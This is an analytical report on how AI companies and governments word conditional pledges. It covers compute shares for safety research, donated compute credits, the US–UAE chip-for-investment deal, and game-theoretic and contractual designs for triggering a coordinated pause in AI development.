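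The amount of compute a percentage pledge provides depends heavily on what the percentage is taken of. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100,000 GPUs in the first year and doubles its stock every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth. It uses 30 per cent of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers. Each GPU runs continuously, for 8,760 hours a year. The developer promises "20 per cent of our compute for safety over four years".

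Over the four years, the developer has 1.5 million GPU-years (100,000 + 200,000 + 400,000 + 800,000), where a GPU-year is one chip running for a year. Its promise could mean any of the following.

| What the 20 per cent is a share of | GPU-years for safety | GPU-hours for safety |
|---|---|---|
| One year's use of the first-year stock, spread over four years | 20,000 | 175 million |
| The research part of the first-year stock, in each of four years | 24,000 | 210 million |
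| The whole first-year stock, in each of four years | 80,000 | 701 million |
| All research compute, including future purchases | 90,000 | 788 million |
| All compute, including future purchases | 300,000 | 2,628 million |

The largest amount is 15 times the smallest. The developer could describe any of these amounts as 20 per cent, and its safety researchers might well have assumed it meant the last one.

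With a fixed base, the pledged compute also becomes a smaller share of the developer's total as the company grows. If the developer sets aside 20,000 chips, one fifth of its first-year stock, those chips make up only 2.5 per cent of its stock by the fourth year. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" suggests a fixed base, so if OpenAI now used 3 per cent of its compute for safety, that alone would not show that it had broken its pledge. But all of Kahn's sources said that the team received nothing close to 20 per cent even of the compute secured by July 2023.

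The word "secured" is also a problem because a company can secure compute long before it can use it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by the end of April OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Suppose the invented developer has 100,000 chips running and has ordered another 300,000. Twenty per cent of its secured chips is 80,000, or four fifths of those it can use. Handing them over at once would shut down most of its service, so it would have good reason to spread the promise over several years.

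The amount of computation in a GPU-hour varies, because newer chips do more work in an hour. A developer that gave its safety team the oldest fifth of its chips would deliver 20 per cent of its GPU-hours but a smaller share of its arithmetic operations.

Matching pledges have all these problems too. If a rival reserves 20 per cent of its research compute and has the same mix of uses as the invented developer, it reserves only 6 per cent of its total. A company that has promised to match its rival's "share of compute" could then have to reserve either 20 per cent or 6 per cent of its own total, depending on how the promise is interpreted. The two companies would have to agree on a base, a date and a unit before they could tell whether they had matched each other.

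### Credits for public research

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy runs it and wants American scientists and engineers to achieve twice as much within ten years. Companies contribute through a consortium set up in February 2026. In slides from May, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens (the units developers use to meter language model use), expertise or other in-kind support. By 22 July the department had announced more than $800 million in commitments, which combined compute, model access, expertise and direct funding.

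A much larger sum followed on 8 October, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, which are allowances that a researcher can spend on a company's computing services. The Vanguard USA lists the amounts:

- NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, pledged $1 billion;
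- its competitor AMD pledged $500 million;
- OpenAI pledged $200 million;
- Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each;
- AMP and Emerald AI pledged $100 million each;
- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Armada, Crusoe and Micron pledged $50 million each.

None of these pledges appears to depend on what a rival or a legislature does. The companies may have found it easy to give unconditionally because the programme can benefit them too. According to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, large teams that applied for a share of $293 million in Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and every other type of organisation in the first 278 awards.

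The White House left out most of what an outsider would need to check delivery. The Vanguard USA notes that the White House specified no period, no division among the more than 15 federal agencies involved, and no method for calculating the dollar values. Without a stated period, nobody could say whether the companies were late if they had delivered $100 million by the end of 2027. It is also unclear whether the October total includes the commitments announced in July. As of 25 November, the White House science office had listed no further releases about delivery.

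AWS made a more specific pledge of up to $50 million in credits over three years, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* (2026). Federal science agencies and their research partners submit proposals, and the selected projects receive credits on their existing contracts. If this programme is AWS's contribution to the $2.4 billion, as seems likely, the White House counted a maximum as a firm amount. AWS could keep its pledge and still give much less, for instance if few good proposals arrived.

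NVIDIA made a similar donation to Britain on 14 October, this time specifically for safety. It promised computing time worth $50 million a year for five years. Researchers must use it to study the safety and security of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Some will go to work with Imperial College London and two new laboratories, one led by the University of Oxford and the other by University College London, but most will go to other British researchers. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* links the gift to Britain's hope of leading in the evaluation of AI risks, although the country has no major AI developer of its own.

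NVIDIA will pay British cloud companies in its partner network to supply the compute, so some of the money may come back to it as chip sales. When it announced the pledge, it had not yet chosen those companies or agreed commercial terms with them. It also warned that its expectations, including those about the value, timing and delivery of the compute, might not be met. American listed companies routinely publish such warnings, so this one does not suggest bad faith.

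| Pledge | Amount | Period | Who receives it | Basis of the dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, all eleven companies | $2.4 billion | Not stated | More than 15 agencies; division not stated | Not stated |
| AWS's programme | Up to $50 million | Three years | Selected projects | Credits on existing contracts; prices not stated |
| NVIDIA in Britain | $250 million | Five years, $50 million in each | British researchers; shares not stated | Not stated; terms still to be agreed |

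The price used to value a compute pledge may matter most to the researchers. At a hypothetical discounted price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys 20 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 2,300 chips running all year. At a hypothetical list price of $5, it buys half as much. A donor that uses the list price can therefore announce twice as much as one that uses the discounted price, for the same chips and hours.

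Companies can avoid this problem by pledging a number of chips. In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) promised up to 120,000 of its Blackwell chips for commercial data centres in Britain, which it and its partners would build and operate by the end of 2026. An inspector could count those chips without knowing what they cost, though "up to" again sets no minimum.

### Chips in exchange for investment

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reached a preliminary agreement in May 2025 that made chip exports conditional on investment. The UAE could import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030, according to TechInformed. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that the UAE would in return invest one dollar for every dollar's worth of chips it received. The United States had restricted sales of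 such chips to the Gulf since 2023 for fear that they would reach China, so the Commerce Department could enforce the agreement by withholding the next export licence.

The two governments have been clearer about the ratio than about which investments count. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), listed data centres, energy, advanced manufacturing and critical minerals in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), describes the commitment more narrowly as matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Emirati state-backed AI company G42, said, "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the ..." (quoted in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025)). A copper mine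 might count under the ambassador's list, but it would not be AI infrastructure, and G42 could hardly claim that it matched a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

A broad definition of matching investment could make the condition almost meaningless. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the UAE also committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. That is $280,000 for each of 500,000 chips, several times what an AI chip costs. If the whole commitment counts, the UAE could meet the condition several times over with investments it had already promised.

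The Commerce Department issued the first licences in October 2025. The National's *US 'approves first Nvidia chips' to the UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) cites an American official who said approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. Approval thus apparently depended on the plans rather than on money already spent. These accounts mention no independent auditor, and the American government seems to have judged the plans itself.

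American officials held licences back. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first ones, worth several billion dollars, went to American customers such as Oracle for projects in the UAE. They excluded G42, although the agreement allotted it a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year. The Star's sources said that further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans unfolded. In November the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi company. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), it reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

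Other issues besides investment also held up the chips. Just Security mentions security and reporting requirements, G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei, and worries in Congress about the UAE's relations with China. It also notes that, before the November approvals, the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency firm set up by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Because any of these could have influenced the outcome, the episode is only moderate evidence that the matching condition worked. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unspecified size.

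The Commerce Department then changed the arrangement with a rule, issued on 10 July 2026, that lets the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as G42 and its affiliate Core42. The two Emirati companies have approval for 270 days, after which they must become American companies or apply to stay on the list.

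Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected press reports that the rule had removed all licensing requirements. Both descriptions are fair, because the listed recipients gained a great deal of freedom while other Emirati companies still need a licence.

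The rule weakened the matching condition in practice. Mondaq's commentary describes the approvals as subject to the UAE's "reaffirmed commitment" to matching investment, which is a renewed promise, whereas the October 2025 licences followed concrete plans. The United States can also no longer inspect the investment before each new licence for the approved companies, so to put pressure on G42 it would have to withdraw an approval or let it lapse. The Commerce Department emphasised the alliance more than investment in justifying the rule. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* reports that the department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its role in the American-Israeli strikes that began in February, though it also mentioned trade and more than $1 trillion of existing Emirati investment in the United States.

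That war also made the chips harder to use. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Satellite images reviewed by Just Security suggest that work continued on Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt site that G42 is building with OpenAI and others, but the fighting has almost certainly slowed it. Just Security calculates that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital invested. Emirati investors might then prefer to build in America even without a matching requirement.

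As the rule stood in July, G42 and Core42 would keep their licence-free status until 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). In early December 2026, the Commerce Department had about four months left to decide whether to ask for proof of the investment before renewing that status.

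## How conditional offers take hold or stall

Under the chip agreement with the UAE, American officials could look at an Emirati investment plan before deciding whether to issue a licence. Two developers that each promise "We will pause if the other pauses" have no such order of moves. They keep their promises if both pause or if both carry on training, so the pledges rule out a one-sided pause but don't determine whether either developer pauses.

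*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) points out this gap and some worse ones. If one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both promises. Similarly, two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's can't both keep their promises.

Matching pledges about compute allow even more outcomes. Suppose two developers each promise to reserve the same share of their compute for safety research as the other, up to 20 per cent. Both keep their promises at any equal share from 0 to 20 per cent. If each instead promises one percentage point more than the other, up to 20 per cent, both keep their promises only by reserving 20 per cent each. A developer that preferred 5 per cent would refuse to sign that version.

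If two developers' pledges both have escape clauses, the wording also allows both to keep a safeguard or both to drop it. The developers will probably stay with the status quo, so an existing safeguard would tend to survive, while a mutual pause would tend not to begin.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether the developers can move from racing to a joint pause depends on what each would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. Each hunter wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

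*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out the payoffs for two countries, and the same arithmetic can apply to two developers. Survival is worth 1 to each. Control over the technology is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one races and takes it all. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each, and racing against a paused rival is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

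These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, but changing one number turns it into a stag hunt. The payoffs in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that a lone racer is as dangerous as two.

| Outcome for one developer | Lone racer: 20% risk | Lone racer: 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

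The switch happens at a risk of 34 per cent. Gan concedes that the values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't describe any real company. The mechanism still matters because people disagree about where the danger comes from. Someone who thinks it comes mainly from haste will expect a lone racer to be fairly safe, since nobody is chasing it, and will see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the systems are hard to control, however slowly one company builds them, is more likely to see a stag hunt.

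*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states that has not been peer reviewed, varies more of the assumptions. In its model, racing is the only stable outcome when the rivals are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe. If losing control would do more harm, or winning would bring less advantage, mutual restraint can become stable, though each side may still need assurance about the other. If the harm would be greater still, both pause without any agreement. Under some assumptions, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races to overtake it, so a promise by the leader to pause "if the laggard does" would accomplish nothing.

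The press has mostly assumed that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which cooperation is harder, as in Axios' headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Some insiders seem to agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

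Different promises by the same companies may also involve different strategic games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That fits the events of September, when Altman matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within a day but no rival matched its offer to pause. One case isn't much evidence, though, and companies also give up far less by accepting evaluators than by pausing.

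A less hopeful possibility is that a developer prefers a joint race to a joint pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, each round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint racing therefore gives the higher expected score unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent, and a developer that estimates a lower risk does not want its pledge triggered.

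The game also determines what a pledge has to accomplish. In the prisoner's dilemma column, a developer whose rival has verifiably paused still gains 0.7 by racing, so the pledge needs a penalty at least that large. In the stag hunt column, that developer would rather join the pause, and good information may be enough. An unconditional pause by one developer would then lead the other to pause too, provided the other noticed it and saw the payoffs the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional pause would encourage the rival to race ahead. This is why *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) concludes that a conditional commitment can overcome the dilemma and an unconditional one can't.

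### How sure a promisor has to be

Suppose a report arrives that the rival has paused. Let *b* be the promisor's gain from joint restraint if the report is true, and *c* its loss from pausing alone if the report is false, both compared with training on. If *p* is the chance that the rival has really paused, given the report, then pausing is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The promisor should act when this is at least zero, which means when

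*p* ≥ *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, *p* must be at least 0.8. In the stag hunt column above, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.6, so two thirds is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma column, *b* is negative, so no degree of confidence is enough. A penalty of 1.1 for racing on after the rival has paused would raise *b* there to 0.4, the same as *c*, and make the threshold one half.

A verifier's report rarely settles whether a rival has paused, because the verifier can pass a cheat. Suppose 400 rivals claim to have paused, half of them are honest, and the verifier passes 90 per cent of honest parties, or 180 rivals. For the promisor to be 80 per cent sure that a rival that passed is honest, no more than 45 of the 200 cheats may pass, or 22.5 per cent. In general, the tolerable rate of wrongly passed cheats is the pass rate for honest parties, times the prior odds of honesty, times *b*/*c*.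 If the promisor initially thinks that only one rival in five is honest, the limit falls to about 5.6 per cent. Distrustful rivals therefore need much better inspection than friendly ones before they can act on the same pledge. These rates are invented, and real ones depend on what the inspectors measure.

A short first pause can help if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. A rival can hardly overtake anyone in a week, so being fooled for that long does little harm, while a week of successful joint restraint might teach both sides a lot about the inspectors. But if *b* and *c* shrink in the same proportion, the threshold does not change.

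Inspection can deter cheating as well as inform the promisor, and deterrence may require less inspection than informing does. Suppose, as in Gan's example, that a cheat who is caught in time gets 1.0, the payoff of a joint race, and one who escapes gets 3.2. Honest restraint yields 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. But if the promisor at first thought its rival equally likely to comply or cheat, a year of inspection this weak with no reported violation would leave it only about 60 per cent sure that the rival was complying. To rely on such a system, it would have to start out more trusting because it already believed that the incentives would deter cheating.

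Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start. Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a follower that cheated at month 24 would catch up in only 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the parties must buy more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

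The closer the rivals are, the less time an agreement lasts. If they are exactly level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, and monitoring can deter cheating only if a small lead is useless. If a cheater needs a 12-month lead to win decisively, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it never begins. These figures depend on invented payoffs, and Gan warns against reading them as the lifetime of a treaty. The mechanism still seems sound, and it suggests that a promise to pause training would last longer if it also restricted chip purchases. Even with adequate monitoring, both sides racing remains a stable outcome in his model, so inspections can make a pause possible but don't guarantee one.

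### Everyone, or most of them

A conditional pledge that requires every party to act becomes harder to trigger as more parties join. If five developers each act independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all five act is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the pledge allows one absentee, so that only four need to act, the chance rises to 74 per cent.

But the company that stays out may be the one whose restraint mattered most. To prevent this, a drafter can, for instance, require four participants including the current leader, and the chance of meeting that condition is about 66 per cent. A drafter can also name two or three indispensable companies and require a minimum number of the others.

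The developers' decisions may not be independent. They share investors, regulators and a news cycle, so the same event may sway all of them. In the extreme case, either a friendly administration takes office, with probability 0.8, and every developer acts, or an unfriendly one takes office and none do. Requiring a quorum of four then gives the same 80 per cent chance of success as requiring unanimity.

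The other hidden factor is that each party's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, because the pledges are conditional. Five cautious companies that would each act if they expected the others to might all act or all do nothing. A quorum also changes the incentive to stay out. Under unanimity, a developer that stays out prevents the pause it hoped to profit from. If four are enough, each of the five would like to be the one that keeps training, so the probability of 0.8 may not hold under the new rule.

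### Promises about promises

Parties can remove the ambiguity by making their commitments depend on the other side's promise instead of its actions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The flexible lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type, which is known before either acts, so two flexible lawyers must cooperate. Neither spouse gains by switching to a tough lawyer.

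The equivalent for AI developers would be "We will pause on 1 March if every company listed here has signed this text by 1 February." If they all sign, every company must pause. No company has to wait for another to pause first, because the pledge depends on signatures, which come before the pause and which anyone can check.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposes a rigorous meaning for the sentence "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". Two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each submit a computer program that can read the other's program. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched ends up worse off, so mutual cooperation is stable.

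Requiring identical text is a serious weakness. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls such arrangements "extremely fragile", because two slightly different versions of the same cooperative program will defect against each other. Companies' lawyers would presumably word their pledges slightly differently. A single text that everyone signs avoids that problem. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a contract in an estate agent's office that takes effect only if buyer and seller sign the same one.

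Their main theorem is that suitable devices can make any outcome stable if it gives each of two players at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. For anyone hoping for a pause, this is less encouraging than it sounds, because many outcomes qualify, including bad ones, and the players still have to agree on one. They suggest that the players talk beforehand. In an unfinished draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims that a designer can always find a protocol that reaches an efficient outcome, but someone would still have to design it and persuade the companies to use it.

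A company also differs from a program because its board can change the promise after the others have read it, as Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy illustrate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that the parties must reveal their commitment strategies or code, which may be impractical. For a developer, doing so might disclose how far ahead it thinks it is.

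Matching to the lowest offer is a simple device of the same family. Each party names a number, and the smallest binds them all. The economist Peter Cramton and his co-authors have promoted this approach for carbon prices under the slogan "I will if you will". A developer that wants everyone to pause for eight weeks has no reason to name another figure, since a lower one could only shorten the common pause and a higher one could only commit it to more than it wants. The drawback is that the least willing party decides for everyone. If five developers name pauses of 12, 10, 8, 6 and 2 weeks, all five pause for two.

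### Contracts that refund the contribution

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute to something only if enough others do. Tabarrok (1998) explains it in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* using the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. The figures are one resident's payoffs for helping or refusing.

| When work begins | Helps, others help | Refuses, others help | Helps, others refuse | Refuses, others refuse |
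|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with whoever turns up | 900 | 950 | −100 | 0 |
| Only if enough people sign up | 900 | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if everyone signs up | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule removes the fear of wasted effort, and the third also removes the reward for shirking. A contract that starts nothing until enough parties have signed reduces *c* in the threshold above to zero during signing, so even a small chance of success justifies signing. Once the pause begins, a signatory can still cheat, and *c* rises above zero again. A donor can get money back, but a developer can't recover six weeks of lost training, so the contract has to collect promises before anyone stops work.

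Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study the version with money. People contribute what they like towards a streetlight, and the collector returns everything if the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the stable outcomes are efficient, provided that players avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and that the strategies they use remain good choices when others make small mistakes. They also assume that everyone knows what the streetlight is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption. Rival developers don't know how much a pause is worth to one another.

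Tabarrok worries more about pessimism. Under the unanimity rule, everyone refusing is also a stable outcome. If signing takes any effort, even a walk to the town hall, a resident who expects one neighbour to refuse will stay at home, which confirms other pessimists' expectation that someone would refuse.

In a dominant assurance contract, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $80 a head. With a $5 bonus and a requirement that all ten sign, someone who signs gains $20 if the others do and $5 if they don't. Someone who refuses gets nothing either way, so signing is better in both cases, and if everyone reasons this way the organiser never pays the bonus. The same article reports a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such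 contracts increased the provision of public goods.

A government could try this with a pause by offering, for example, free computing time to each developer that signed up to a pause that then failed to start. If every developer wanted a joint pause, the offer would cost nothing. If one refused to sign, the government would owe the others the computing time and there would still be no pause. A company confident that another would refuse could sign just to get the computing time. Tabarrok shows that when valuations are spread evenly and unknown to a profit-seeking organiser, his dominant assurance contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* expresses doubt that such contracts can raise much money when the organiser can't identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

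### A registrar

A registrar could hold signed pledges and bring them into force together. No company would have to go first, and each could set its own condition. The registrar starts by assuming that every company takes part, removes any whose condition is unmet, and repeats this until no more drop out. The remaining companies must all pause on the same date.

Suppose five developers pledge to pause on the condition that at least 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 developers take part, counting themselves. If all five take part, every condition holds and the registrar activates all the pledges. Without the registrar, they might wait forever, because none of them is willing to pause alone. Now suppose the last developer requires six participants instead of five. The registrar removes it because its condition can't be met. That leaves four, so the developer that requires five drops out, then the one that requires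 four, and so on until none remain. One developer's slightly higher requirement has prevented the whole pause. A good registrar would tell that developer what effect its requirement had, and perhaps allow a second round.

Such a body would fit what the companies have asked for. Fortune reported in July that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In one version of the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests several developers' models, which would give one body both the evidence and the power to activate the promises.

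The registrar would learn confidential plans, including which company is least willing to stop, and could leak them or favour one party. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes more generally that mediators may act strategically, and that legal contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce. The registrar's list also proves only that the companies signed. After activation, each company still needs to know whether its rivals have stopped, and the same threshold for *p* applies.

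### A walkout by researchers

A proposal posted in May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies the threshold idea to employees. Each signatory would stop working on model advancement for at least K months if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs internationally" signed the same statement. Signatories could take leave, walk out against company policy, or turn up and work only on safety. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests a survey to find values that people would accept. Its provisional list of developers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

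The pledge takes effect once a set number of people have signed, which avoids the loop in which everyone waits for everyone else to walk out. A website would check where signatories worked, keep their names secret until that number was reached, and publish a tally for each company without naming the company. This is an assurance contract that protects signatories with secrecy instead of a refund, since an employer shouldn't learn who signed a pledge that failed. By its own account, the proposal has no fully safe way to verify a work email address, so this protection is not quite complete.

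The rule requires a quorum within each company and unanimity across companies, and the unanimity requirement makes the trigger much less likely to be met. If each of the seven companies had an independent 0.8 probability of reaching N, all of them would do so about 21 per cent of the time, and at least six would 58 per cent of the time. According to the proposal, Chinese researchers would face additional government scrutiny. If the probability at the two Chinese companies were only 0.2, the chance of all seven reaching N would fall to about 1 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the five American and British-American companies alone. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the trigger far more likely, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

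The threshold for an individual is probably high. A researcher who walks out can lose a salary and a job, and one on an H-1B visa would have 60 days to find another sponsor. One person's absence also adds little once hundreds have left. If 150 people have signed at a company where N is 100, any one of them could withdraw without affecting the trigger, so people are most tempted to withdraw where support is strongest. Publishing the names after the trigger would counteract this, because colleagues could see who had promised to leave but was still at work. A fund to replace lost pay would help more directly. With *b* = 1, halving *c* from 4 to 2 lowers the required confidence from 80 to 67 per cent.

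The public tallies could encourage people to sign as a company's count approached N, or discourage them if it stalled at a dozen. According to the proposal, the tallies would be valuable even if the walkout never happened, because they would show that researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice. The proposal also suggests letting people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change, but if they can do so freely until the last minute, signing commits them to almost nothing and the tallies show little about their willingness. A deadline for withdrawing would make the tallies more informative, but it would also make people slower to sign.

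More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Axios. Signing didn't commit them to anything, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many would join a walkout.

Even a successful walkout might slow progress less than its organisers hoped. One reader of the proposal objected that capabilities may depend more on resources than on researchers. He also estimated that the developers he distrusted were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would require xAI's staff to join the walkout. The reply was that companies still need researchers, though the period in which researchers have this leverage may be closing. Axios reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, but a company that has automated most of its programming may still need people to decide which experiments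 to run.

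## Stating the condition so that it can be checked

The researchers' walkout would begin once a website had counted enough signatures, which is about as clear as a trigger gets. Several of the companies' own pledges depend on phrases such as "comparable safeguards" or "a significant lead", and two honest people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the condition holds. Four questions help to separate clear triggers from vague ones:

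1. Can outsiders observe whether the event has happened?
2. Does the trigger name the actor whose conduct counts?
3. Does it set a date or a period?
4. Does someone have the authority to declare it met?

A drafter can add a missing name, date or judge in a few words. Making the condition observable is harder, because no wording lets outsiders see inside a rival's data centre. The table lists triggers roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

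| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Actor | Date | Who could declare it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law enacted | Yes | The legislature | Signature or entry into force | Anyone who reads the official record |
| A policy published | Yes, but not whether the company follows it | A company | Publication | Anyone, unless the policy must meet a standard |
| A waiting period observed | Not without records of how the company used the model | A company | Needs a defined start | An evaluator with those records |
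| A share of compute | Not without the company's accounts | A company | Needs an accounting period | An auditor |
| A capability score | Only for models that outsiders can test | Whoever builds the model | Needs a test date | A testing body |
| "Comparable safeguards" | The release, but only some of the safeguards | Any other frontier developer | The rival's release | OpenAI, under its own framework |
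| "A significant lead" | No, because it depends on unreleased models | All competitors | None | Anthropic, under its own policy |

A pledge that depends on a law passing can still be open to dispute. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three export-control bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. A developer could promise to act when one of them becomes law, and anyone could check whether it had. But Congress might first fold the bill into a larger one or remove its main provision, so the pledge should give the bill's title and describe the provision that must become law. The drafter has more to specify when no bill exists. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Amodei's essay named no text, sponsor or committee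 for his proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement.

The condition "comparable safeguards" can't be checked without a way to compare different kinds of safeguards. One developer might filter dangerous questions about biology, while another removes the relevant material from its training data. A drafter could replace the phrase with a test, such as whether the rival's model gives useful answers to more than 5 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Outsiders could run that test on any released model, but it would not measure how well the rival protects the model's weights.

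"A significant lead" is a worse condition because people could dispute whether the usual gap between developers meets it. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A leading developer might often meet a three-month threshold but almost never a six-month one. Checking even a figure in months would require information about rivals' unreleased models. An intermediary could collect each company's test results in confidence and announce only whether the gap exceeds the agreed figure.

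### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a numerical trigger in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, an evaluator takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has *n* tokens and those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

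perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

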